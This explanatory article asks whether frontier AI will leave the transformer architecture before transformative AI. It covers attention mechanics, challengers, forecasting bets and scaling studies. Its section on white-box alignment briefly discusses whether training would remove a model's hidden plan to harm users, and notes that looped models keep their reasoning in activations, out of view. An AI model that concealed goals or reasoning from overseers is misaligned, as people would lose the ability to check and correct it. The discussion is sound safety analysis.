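# Will frontier AI leave the transformer before transformative AI arrives?

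## What a transformer is, and why safety researchers care whether it lasts

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the layered mathematical functions that learn from examples and underlie nearly all current AI. Eight researchers at Google published it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. It became the basis of large language models such as GPT-3 and of the chatbots that followed, and it spread to work on images and proteins. The transformer replaced recurrent networks as the leading design for language, and another design could replace it. AI safety researchers care whether that happens before AI becomes powerful enough to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, because most of their tools for examining language models were developed on transformers.

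### One token through the network

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a transformer with an encoder, which processed the source sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder, which makes them easier to describe.

Most readers will complete "The owl lunged at the squirrel but caught only the tip of its" with "tail", and will take the tail to be the squirrel's. The example is loosely adapted from one in Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* (2022). To predict the same word, a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The English–German model of 2017 had about 37,000 of them. In training, the model learns a vector, or row of numbers, for each token on the list, called the token's embedding. An embedding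 had 512 numbers in the 2017 model and can have more than ten thousand in large models. Attention alone takes no account of word order, so the 2017 model also added to each embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position.

Now follow the last token, "its". At the start its vector carries information about the word "its" and where it stands, and nothing whatever about squirrels. Attention is the operation that brings the squirrel in. The attention layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query for "its" with the key of each token so far, which gives a number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns these scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and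 add up to one. The output for "its" is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. As a made-up example, suppose only three tokens matter and their scores after the division are 2 for "squirrel", 1 for "owl" and 0 for "tip". Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two-thirds of what "its" receives comes from "squirrel".

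Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In the 2017 model $d_k$ was 64, so without the division, scores would typically be about 8 above or below zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push softmax into a region where the gradients, the signals the network learns from, become extremely small. Dividing by 8 brings the variance back to 1.

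During training the model receives the whole text at once, so a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, the model could look up the word it is supposed to predict. Each layer also runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, so one could link "its" to "squirrel" while another tracked the grammar.

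The feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that widens it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), sets the negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that brings it back to 512. An attention operation and a feed-forward block make up one layer. The 2017 decoder had six layers, each with an extra attention step for reading the source sentence, and GPT-3 has 96.

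Both blocks add their output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Later layers take their input from it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. The residual stream is therefore an obvious place to look when inspecting a transformer.

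After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector for "its" by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, ideally high for "tail" and low for "wing". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory (the KV cache) so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time.

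*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of attention: the number of query–key comparisons needed to read a prompt grows with the square of its length, and the KV cache grows in proportion to the length. In 2017, attention still looked efficient for translating sentences rather than whole books. For n tokens with vectors of width d, an attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², so attention needed fewer operations when the text had fewer tokens than the vector had numbers, as sentences for translation nearly always did. Attention could also process every position at once during training, while a recurrent network has to take them in order. The larger 2017 model trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English–German results by more than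 2 points on BLEU, the standard score for machine translation.

### The challengers

The designs that compete with the transformer mostly change one of these steps and leave a good deal of the rest in place.

A recurrent layer replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size state, a compressed record of the past that it updates as each token comes in. The main kinds are linear attention, which reworks the attention formula, and state-space models such as Mamba, which take their update rule from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Memory use stops growing with the text, but, as Tan and colleagues point out, the model cannot retrieve an individual past token. "Squirrel" remains available only to the extent that the state has preserved it. These layers bring back recurrence, whose removal the 2017 paper presented as its main simplification.

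A hybrid uses recurrent layers for most of its token mixing (the movement of information between positions) and keeps some attention layers for precise look-up. IBM's Granite 4.0 models, for instance, consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers with an occasional attention layer, and the company claims they use up to 70% less memory.

A transformer with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, puts each token through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. The recurrence runs through the layers rather than along the text. The extra passes add computation without adding weights, and any reasoning in them stays in the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and never appears as text.

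A text diffusion model refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. It starts from a stretch of blank or scrambled positions and revises them over several passes until the text is finished. The network that does this can itself be a transformer.

### White-box methods

White-box methods read or change a model's activations, weights or gradients, while black-box methods use only its prompts and answers.

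A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To test whether those activations distinguish true statements from false ones, a researcher can run a few thousand of each through the model, record the residual-stream vector at some layer for each statement, and train a probe to separate the two groups. If the probe also works on new statements, the vector contains information about whether a statement is true, though the model may not use it.

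Researchers can change a network's activations as well as read them, by adding a steering vector. To make one for politeness, they average the activations over a set of polite replies and subtract the average over a set of rude ones. They then add the difference to the residual stream while the model generates text. If the vector works, the text is more polite.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. The researcher then reads the passages on which an entry is active and tries to label the entry. One entry might respond to legal boilerplate and another to text about small mammals.

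Some work depends much more on the details of attention. Elhage and colleagues showed that the effect of an attention head has two separable parts, one that sets which tokens it moves information from and one that sets what information it moves. This let them trace how very small transformers pick up patterns from their prompts and identify the heads responsible, which they named induction heads. They studied models without feed-forward blocks, partly because they had made much less progress in understanding those blocks. So they best understood attention, the component that a recurrent layer would replace.

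### The white-box argument for optimism

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that this kind of access makes AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, easier than pessimists suppose. She believed it was the first written version of the argument. It starts with children, whom parents and teachers have to shape from the outside, by example, reward and punishment. EEG and fMRI pick up only coarse traces of brain activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Even so, most children grow up reasonably pro-social.

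Developers have far better tools for shaping a neural network than anyone has for shaping a person, because they have what Belrose calls "full read-write access" to its internals. Backpropagation calculates the direction in which changing the weights would most improve the network on any measure the developers choose, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in that direction. Nobody can do this to a brain. The argument is that if crude tools work tolerably well on humans, much more precise ones should work at least as well on machines.

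Belrose also claimed, more boldly, that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. A secret plan to kill the user would take up circuitry without earning better feedback, so training should tend to remove it. This is the weakest step in the argument, because gradient descent acts on whatever affects the score, and a plan that never shows in the model's behaviour during training may affect the score very little.

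Later in 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope expanded the case in the essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% and pointed out another advantage over psychology: developers can reset a model and repeat an experiment on it as often as they like.

Some critics accept that researchers have access to a model's weights but question how much this helps. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls the access a reason for hope, but says there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside, and that interpretability research is closing it slowly. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it did not output "banana".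 He contrasted this with an aircraft that pitches left in thin air, whose designers could probably explain the fault quite soon. He granted that anyone with the model can look at every weight and run gradient descent on it, but he didn't think either fact settled much about the risk, and he wished everyone would stop using the words "white box" and "black box".

Byrnes's other objection bears directly on whether the transformer lasts. He argued that Pope and Belrose took properties of present language models as evidence about future AI, and that this evidence would be worthless if future AI came from a substantially different kind of training. He expects future AI to be more like a brain, learning by trial and reward and continuing to change its own weights as it works. Researchers could reset such a system and test it a thousand times, but the results would describe a network that no longer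 exists once the system learns something new. He asked Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay in advance for any AI of that sort.

In the comments under Byrnes's post, Belrose denied that the argument needs AGI to resemble a language model. She said it needs only that developers align the system with some kind of white-box optimisation, and that if the system learns on the job, they can let it learn during the experiments too. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought Byrnes was too pessimistic about the apple question. He guessed that researchers could have a fairly rigorous toolkit for such questions in less than a decade, provided the field does not keep switching to architectures that work by entirely different mechanisms and make the earlier interpretability work irrelevant.

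Belrose's answer and Sotala's condition are compatible because they concern different tools. Gradient descent requires only that one can compute how a small change in each weight would alter the result. Recurrent layers, loops and text diffusion all allow that, so her core argument would still hold if designs changed in any of these ways. Knowledge of how one particular design works is harder to transfer to another. An earlier project, Distill Circuits, had tried to reverse-engineer vision networks, but when Elhage and colleagues turned to transformers, they found that many details of the design required a rather different approach. Their framework came out in December 2021, four and a half years after the transformer did. Some of that delay must reflect how few people were working on the problem, and a larger field with better tools would presumably move faster. But if a new design reached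 the frontier two years before transformative AI, even half that delay would be too long.

### Transformative AI, and three views of what comes before it

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it, roughly, as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected that it is far from obvious what would make the effects of an advance "comparable" to those of the industrial revolution.

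Forecasters therefore tend to predict something else, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Transformative AI* distinguishes AGI, which is defined by a system's capabilities, from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. AGI could exist for years before the economy looked very different, and a set of narrower systems might transform the economy without any of them being general. Another common stand-in for transformative AI is the automated AI researcher, a system that can do the work of an AI company's research staff, regardless of how well it does other jobs. It could plausibly arrive before either AGI or transformative AI.

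The choice of milestone can change the answer. Suppose a transformer becomes the first automated AI researcher and designs a better architecture, which then transforms the economy. The transformer would have lasted until the first automated AI researcher, but not until transformative AI.

There are three main views about how things will go:

- The transformer lasts: the first transformative systems will still be stacks of attention and feed-forward layers, larger and better trained than today's but recognisably the same design.
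- Developers replace it part by part, with recurrent layers, loops or a new order of generation, until little of the 2017 design remains, though no single model marks the break.
- Transformative AI needs something different in kind, such as a system that keeps learning as it works, and the transformer stalls or gives way before anyone gets there.

The part-by-part view dates back to at least 2022, when Atlas Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told Quanta Magazine that future vision models would more likely combine transformers with older convolutional networks than abandon convolutional networks entirely. He also warned against concluding too soon that the transformer would be the final model.

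## What would count as leaving the transformer

If developers replace the transformer part by part, people may never all agree that it has gone. Anyone betting on the question has to choose a test for what counts as a transformer, and people have chosen quite different ones. Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, is a transformer under some tests, but under one of these it qualifies only because of two words in the test's definition. Two forecasters could therefore agree about what engineers will build and still bet against each other because they use different tests.

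### The Frankle–Rush wager

The best-known bet on the subject is between Jonathan Frankle, a Harvard professor when he made it, and Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face. The prediction market Manifold reproduces the proposition in its question *Is attention all you need?*. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks" in natural language processing on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it.

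The proposition does not define "Transformer-like". One trader complained that the wager's page gave no details and asked whether the term covers mixtures of experts, which are models that send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks. Another trader had asked Rush, who replied that such a model is a transformer as long as the experts are. The abstract of the MLSys conference talk *Do we need Attention?* describes the bet as an "off-hand wager", which may explain the lack of detail.

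Rush gave his reasons in an interview with Potts (*Podcast episode*, 2022). He was interested in S4, an early state-space model that did well on some tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded, rather gloomily, that the core design hadn't changed and that code from 2017 would still look much like current code. He was betting that something qualitatively different would come along. But when Potts asked about diffusion, Rush wasn't sure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count, and said he would have to talk to Frankle.

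He also guessed that he would lose. He said people who train very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid major changes even when a better architecture may exist. The wager is therefore partly about which designs companies will pay to scale up, since a better design won't top any benchmarks if nobody has trained it at full size. Frankle, then chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, seems to have held to his side in a November 2024 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures are Unlikely*.

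The word "most" also helps Frankle. According to the State of AI Report, Kimi K3 reached first place in July on the WebDev board of Arena, a site that ranks models, but that is one major task leaderboard, not the overall ranking. Even if both men agreed that K3 is not a transformer, that result alone would not win Rush the bet.

Small changes of wording can affect whether a hybrid counts as a transformer. Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) has the same date as the wager and nearly the same condition, but it covers "transformer" rather than "transformer-like" models. Metaculus' older *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) was about architectures derived from the transformer. A hybrid is certainly derived from the transformer and is arguably transformer-like, but whether it is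 a transformer depends on who is judging.

### Whether linear attention is attention

Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has far more careful criteria. A model is a transformer if attention layers perform most of its token mixing. Softmax attention, linear attention and other direct variants count as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space operations don't. A hybrid of attention and these operations qualifies only if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing, measured by parameter count in the relevant layers.

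The difficulty is that linear attention is itself a form of recurrence. In ordinary attention, the softmax depends on every query–key score at once, so the model has to keep all the old keys and compare each new query with them. The simplest version of linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights. For token t, with query $q_t$, keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ written as rows, the output is then

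$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t k_i^{\top})\,v_i=q_t\sum_{i\le t}k_i^{\top}v_i=q_tS_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t^{\top}v_t$$

The second sum doesn't involve the query, so the model can keep it as a running total, S, adding one term for each new token and throwing the old keys and values away. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. A KV cache for the same head would need 256 numbers per token, so it would be larger than S after 64 tokens.

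So the left-hand side of the equation looks like attention, and the right-hand side is a recurrent layer with a fixed-size state. Mamba-2, the state-space layer in IBM's Granite 4.0 models, has an update of nearly the same form. The main difference is that Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding the new term, so old information fades. Many linear-attention layers do something similar. The criteria still classify linear attention and Mamba-2 differently, counting only one of them as leaving the transformer.

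Kimi K3 shows how much depends on whether linear attention counts as attention. Of its 93 layers, 24 use full softmax attention and 69 use a kind of linear attention. Under the market's criteria, all 93 are attention layers, so K3 is a transformer and not a hybrid. Without the words "linear attention" in the criteria, only the 24 full-attention layers (26%) would count, and K3 would fail. The market's test is based on parameters rather than layers, so K3 could still pass, but only if each full-attention layer had about 2.9 times as many mixing parameters as a linear one (69 ÷ 24). A model with the same proportions but with Mamba-2 in the 69 layers would fail the test as it stands.

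Ideally, we would measure how much each kind of layer contributes to a model's performance. Neither layer counts nor parameter counts do this, though parameters are at least easy to count. Those 24 layers, for example, might handle most of the precise look-ups in a long document.

### A list of permitted changes

The forecaster Matthew Barnett's Manifold question, *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, lists the parts that a "transformer-like" model must have at its core and the changes it may make to them. The required parts are an encoder, a decoder, or both; multi-head self-attention; feed-forward networks that process each position separately; and positional encoding. Barnett judges which model is the most capable.

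The permitted changes are very broad. The designer may replace self-attention with a "close approximation", including kernelized attention, the family that includes linear attention. The designer may also add memory layers, state layers or recurrent connections, and may combine recurrent layers with self-attention. The decoder may produce many tokens in parallel instead of one at a time. These clauses cover hybrids, loops and text diffusion, and a section headed "Other minor modifications" follows them.

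Barnett sets no minimum share for attention, so the list, read literally, would include a model with one attention layer and 92 recurrent ones, as long as it had the other parts. It might also exclude a hybrid without positional encoding, which recurrent layers don't need because they process tokens in order. Barnett can't have intended this, but lists of parts often have this problem because they describe what a typical transformer looked like when someone wrote them.

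The same list appears in Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, where a commenter asked what "at its core" means for a large system in which a transformer is one of several parts. Barnett's wording doesn't specify this, but the first-AGI question on Manifold is decided by whichever model does most of the system's reasoning and planning.

Other definitions depend on how closely a new model resembles existing transformers. Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* takes its test from the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who asks whether the core idea of the best model in 2027 or 2030 will be recognisable as an improved Llama, Meta's family of openly released transformers. He counts diffusion and state-space models as new architectures. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures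 still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, written by the AI researcher Leo Gao, applies a stricter test, under which a model breaks with the transformer only if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks.

It is hard to say whether even a pure state-space model meets Gao's standard. Its token mixing is recurrent, so in that respect it is as far from the transformer as the older recurrent networks were. But it may also stack its layers along a residual stream and train efficiently on long texts in parallel, as transformers do and those older networks mostly did not.

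### Four designs, four tests

The table applies the wager, the first-AGI question, Barnett's list and Carlini's question to four designs. "Yes" means the design still counts as a transformer. Where the criteria don't settle a case, the entry is a judgement about the most natural reading.

| Design | Frankle–Rush wager | First-AGI question | Barnett's list | Carlini's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
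| Hybrid, mostly recurrent layers | Unclear | Yes with linear attention, no with Mamba | Yes | Unclear |
| Looped transformer | Probably yes | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
| Text diffusion built from transformer layers | Unclear; Rush was unsure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pure state-space model | No | No | No | No |

A looped transformer clearly counts as a transformer under the first-AGI question's criteria, because they concern how information moves between tokens and a loop changes only how often each token goes through the layers. Text diffusion also counts, because a diffusion model can use ordinary attention in every layer and the criteria don't require it to write from left to right.

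All four tests exclude pure state-space models but would probably still count looped models as transformers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, reportedly runs its layers in a loop, so it would probably be a transformer under any of them. The choice of test matters for text diffusion and for hybrids such as Kimi K3.

Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* sets an even stricter test for displacing the transformer. Hybrids with transformer components do not count as a loss of dominance, and the transformer must lose its lead in most of four fields, which include language and time-series forecasting. The market would still resolve in the transformer's favour if every leading language model became a hybrid that was nine-tenths Mamba next year.

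### Five levels of change

A yes-or-no question hides most of this, so it helps to record separately which part of the design has changed. The following scale is this reference's own and has no standing elsewhere:

1. Attention changes but remains throughout the model, for example when each token looks at only a selection of the earlier ones.
2. Recurrent layers do most of the token mixing, as in Kimi K3 and Granite 4.0.
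3. The path through depth changes, as in a looped transformer.
4. The order of generation changes, as in text diffusion.
5. The model has no attention-based core, or its weights keep learning while it is in use.

Higher levels are, very roughly, larger departures from the 2017 design, and a model can be at more than one. A hybrid that loops its layers, for example, would be at levels 2 and 3.

The levels are not ordered by how much they harm white-box methods. A level 1 change might ruin an analysis that traces individual attention heads, while researchers can still train probes on the activations of a pure state-space model at level 5. A loop at level 3 might be worse for safety than either, if it moves reasoning out of the text and into the activations.

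On this scale, Barnett's list rules out only level 5 models without an attention-based core. Under Carlini's question, a level 4 model already counts as a break. Under the first-AGI question, a level 2 model can be a break, depending on the type of recurrent layers it uses, but level 3 and 4 models are not.

The criteria leave out continual learning almost entirely. An ordinary transformer that kept updating its weights in use would still count as a transformer under both Barnett's list and the first-AGI question, because both concern how the network is arranged, not when it learns. Yet continual learning is the change that most worried Steven Byrnes, the critic of the white-box argument for optimism. Both markets could resolve in the transformer's favor, and Byrnes could still be right about what matters for safety.

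Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* is the closest published equivalent to a graded scale. It offers four answers: transformers suffice; they remain key but need breakthroughs built on top of them; another kind of large foundation model, such as Mamba or diffusion, replaces them; or AI needs a new paradigm such as JEPA, a design championed by Yann LeCun that predicts abstract representations instead of words or pixels. The second answer would cover most of levels 1 to 3. The third groups Mamba with diffusion, though Mamba replaces attention and a diffusion model may keep all of it.

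### If every successor keeps the name

A sceptic could reasonably say that these distinctions don't matter, because people will call whatever comes next a transformer. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", and OpenAI is unlikely to rename its best-known product just because some layers have changed. Several of the tests also tend to favour the transformer in unclear cases. If the architecture is ambiguous or secret, the first-AGI question on Manifold goes by what the developer calls it, and leading companies publish little about their architectures. Gao's question resolves in the transformer's favour if the result is too close to call.

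A more serious version of the objection is that the boundary is blurred. If linear attention is a recurrence and Mamba-2 is nearly linear attention, perhaps these architectures are all one family, and "transformer" is just the name of its most famous member.

But the family divides sharply on at least one point, because softmax attention has a memory that grows with the text while recurrent layers have a memory of fixed size. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* argues that state-space models have trouble copying text because their memory is fixed, and that any model with a fixed memory size will share the problem, which is not a flaw in Mamba's design. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values, so once there are more possible texts than that, two different texts must leave the model in the same state, and it cannot then reproduce both. This limit applies to any layer with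 a fixed-size state, including one called "attention".

By that criterion, 69 of Kimi K3's layers belong with Mamba and 24 with the original transformer, whatever Moonshot calls the model. Forecasters can ask what share of a frontier model's layers will have a fixed-size memory in 2028. If the developer publishes the design, the answer won't depend on the model's name.

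## The case that the transformer lasts

Nine years after Vaswani and colleagues published it, the transformer is still the design that rivals have to beat. Four claims support the view that it will last until transformative AI. Laboratories have little reason to abandon a design that keeps improving with scale. Rivals that look good in small tests have a poor record in larger ones. A true successor would probably have to be far more efficient. And companies have fitted their chips, software and skills to attention. Each claim is at least partly true, but they are much stronger arguments against wholesale replacement than against gradual replacement.

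### Why laboratories stay with it

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that frontier laboratories don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one as long as large language models keep improving with scale.

Scaling is attractive largely because it is predictable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that a transformer's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly along a power law as developers add parameters, data and computing power. A laboratory can therefore train a series of small models, extrapolate the trend, and estimate how well a much larger model will perform before paying for it. Developers have tested new designs over a smaller range of sizes, and nobody knows whether the trends they see will continue in larger models.

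Suppose a new design would cut the cost of a training run by 30% but has a 10% chance of failing so badly that the company must repeat the run with a transformer. The expected cost is 70% of the usual amount plus 10% for the possible repeat, or 80% in all, so the company should try it. If the chance of failure is 40%, the expected cost is 110%, and the company should stay with the transformer. This calculation leaves out the months lost to a failed run, which may matter more than money to a company in a close race. Rush had something similar in mind when he guessed that he would lose his bet with Frankle. The Chinese company MiniMax took this kind of risk when it built hybrid models, and then went back to full attention.

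But Alexander's argument holds only while scaling produces worthwhile gains, and some researchers think it will stop doing so before transformative AI arrives. If it does, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then more scaling with whichever one works. He was arguing that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new paradigm, not defending the transformer.

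He also has large changes in mind. His list of landmarks treats the transformer and the large language model as a single advance, dated 2017, on a par with deep learning. A hybrid is still a large language model, so he would still be right that laboratories had not risked a new paradigm if they replaced three-quarters of their attention layers. They could also make the change gradually, testing the new layers in a small model and then a medium-sized one before committing a full training run. Moonshot has already committed a full run to such a design, with Kimi K3.

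Small companies have different incentives from frontier laboratories. They have little to gain from training one more ordinary transformer with a fraction of OpenAI's budget, and a lot to gain if an alternative works. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), a debate scheduled for 5 May, matched Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, against speakers from three smaller companies, Pathway, Liquid AI and Sakana AI. Sakana's speaker was Llion Jones, another of the inventors. If one of these companies succeeds with an alternative at moderate scale, larger companies can copy it with much less risk.

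### Rivals that fade with scale

Most published improvements to the transformer don't hold up in a fair test. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) investigated why so few of the changes proposed since 2017 had caught on. They rebuilt dozens of variants in one codebase and compared each with an ordinary transformer of 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed and, where they could, matched either the number of parameters or the amount of computation. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then on language understanding, summarising and question answering tasks. They also trained each variant separately to translate from English to German.

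Most of the changes made no meaningful difference, and some did harm. Many of those that helped were small, such as a better activation function in the feed-forward block (SwiGLU) or a simpler way of normalising the vectors between blocks (RMSNorm). Others added parameters or made the model slower. Several of the helpful changes came from the codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that a gain can depend on implementation details. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was right.

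The Universal Transformer, an early looped design from 2018, used nearly four times as much computation as the baseline and still finished with a higher loss, 2.05 against 1.84. It had only 84 million parameters, because a loop reuses its weights. A further 25 configurations also failed to match the ordinary transformer.

All of this took place at roughly one model size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, to see how each design improved as it grew. The plain transformer improved fastest, though it wasn't always the best at a given size. The Evolved Transformer, a rival found by automated search, scored slightly higher on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE at the smallest size (57.1 against 56.9) but lower at the largest (78.3 against 81.5).

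Performer, a form of linear attention, benefited far less from scale than the plain transformer. Growing from about 224 million to 739 million parameters improved Performer's text prediction by 2.7% and the plain transformer's by 8.4%. On SQuAD, which tests question answering about a passage, Performer's score fell from 37.8 to 30.8 as it grew, while the plain transformer's rose from 86.3 to 88.6.

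These results are four and five years old, but newer ideas haven't fared much better. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 more recent changes (they count 20 by including the unmodified model) with a standard transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each version on 23 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. They also trained the baseline three times from different random seeds to measure how much its score varies by chance.

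Six of the changes seemed to help. But in 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one will look significant by chance, so the team applied a stricter threshold, and only two improvements met it. One of those, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. The other, Softpick, a small adjustment to the softmax, raised the average score by 0.9 percentage points.

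Zhao and colleagues also found that judging a rival by its loss alone can be misleading. Sigmoid attention replaces the softmax with a function that scores each token independently of the others. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but it scored 16 percentage points lower on the tests. A laboratory that extended the loss curve of such a design could have predicted its loss accurately and still overestimated its test performance.

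This record counts less against today's challengers than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left out state-space models and linear attention, and the 2022 study predates Mamba. Neither study tested a hybrid like Kimi K3.

Fixed training settings also favour the transformer, since researchers have spent years finding settings that suit it. Narang and colleagues replied that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on the settings. That is a fair demand for a new activation function but a harsh one for a new architecture. AttnRes, a change to the residual stream that Moonshot's Kimi team had proposed earlier the same year, was one of the worst failures in the 2026 tests, losing 6 points. It may not work outside Moonshot's code, or it may have needed settings that the shared recipe didn't provide.

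The biggest problem with relying on the older studies is that two designs that did badly in them have since come back in improved forms. Kimi K3 uses linear attention, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a loop. Ruling out both ideas because of Performer and the Universal Transformer would have been premature.

This leaves a weaker claim, that any particular new idea will probably fail. Only one of the 19 ideas clearly succeeded. At that rate, a field that produces a hundred ideas a year would have about five successes, though most of them might be as small as Softpick.

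### How much better a successor would have to be

The transformer replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that was a standard choice for language before 2017. The size of its advantage over the LSTM gives a rough idea of how much better a new architecture is when it replaces an old one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured that advantage by training both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each. For both designs, the loss L followed a power law in training compute C:

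$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, which means that ten times as much compute removes 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's.

The gap therefore widens with scale. To reach an avoidable loss ℓ, a design needs compute of $(A/\ell)^{1/\alpha}$. Dividing the LSTM's requirement by the transformer's gives the efficiency gain G:

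$$G(\ell)\propto \ell^{-(1/0.067\,-\,1/0.093)}\approx \ell^{-4.2}$$

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The formula predicts that the transformer's gain grows about 3.6-fold between those two points, and the measured growth is 3.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimate that even an early-style transformer, scaled by the rules of 2020, would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

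No other change they tested affected the scaling exponent nearly as much as the switch from LSTM to transformer. They built a "retro" transformer by undoing four of the changes developers had made since 2017, including the activation function and the way the model encodes position. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's, although the four changes did somewhat reduce the compute needed for training at every scale. They estimate that the switch from LSTM to transformer accounts for 72% of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a successor has to improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, the bar is very high, and none of the refinements they tested made progress towards it.

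The larger figures, including the 352, are much less certain than the widening within the measured range. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 extends the lines by nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. The team estimated the total gain since the LSTM at 3,360 times, but varying the gap between the exponents by 25% either way gave results from 485 to 35,860. A better-tuned LSTM might also reduce the transformer's advantage. The team points out that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers properly, and that recurrent networks never got the same attention.

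If the best improvements do grow with scale, that also helps the transformer, because a true successor would be hard to recognise. The gain from the LSTM to the transformer nearly doubled with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. A new design's advantage might grow at about that rate but start with the design only a quarter as efficient as the transformer in a small experiment. It would draw level only after a hundredfold increase in compute, and would be four times as efficient after another hundredfold. A small company would probably have dropped it by then. According to Alexander, the laboratories with enough compute to find out have the least reason to look.

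Automated research might not remove this obstacle quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities only if there is enough training compute to use them. Even if an automated researcher discovered a much better architecture, it would then have a limited effect until the compute caught up.

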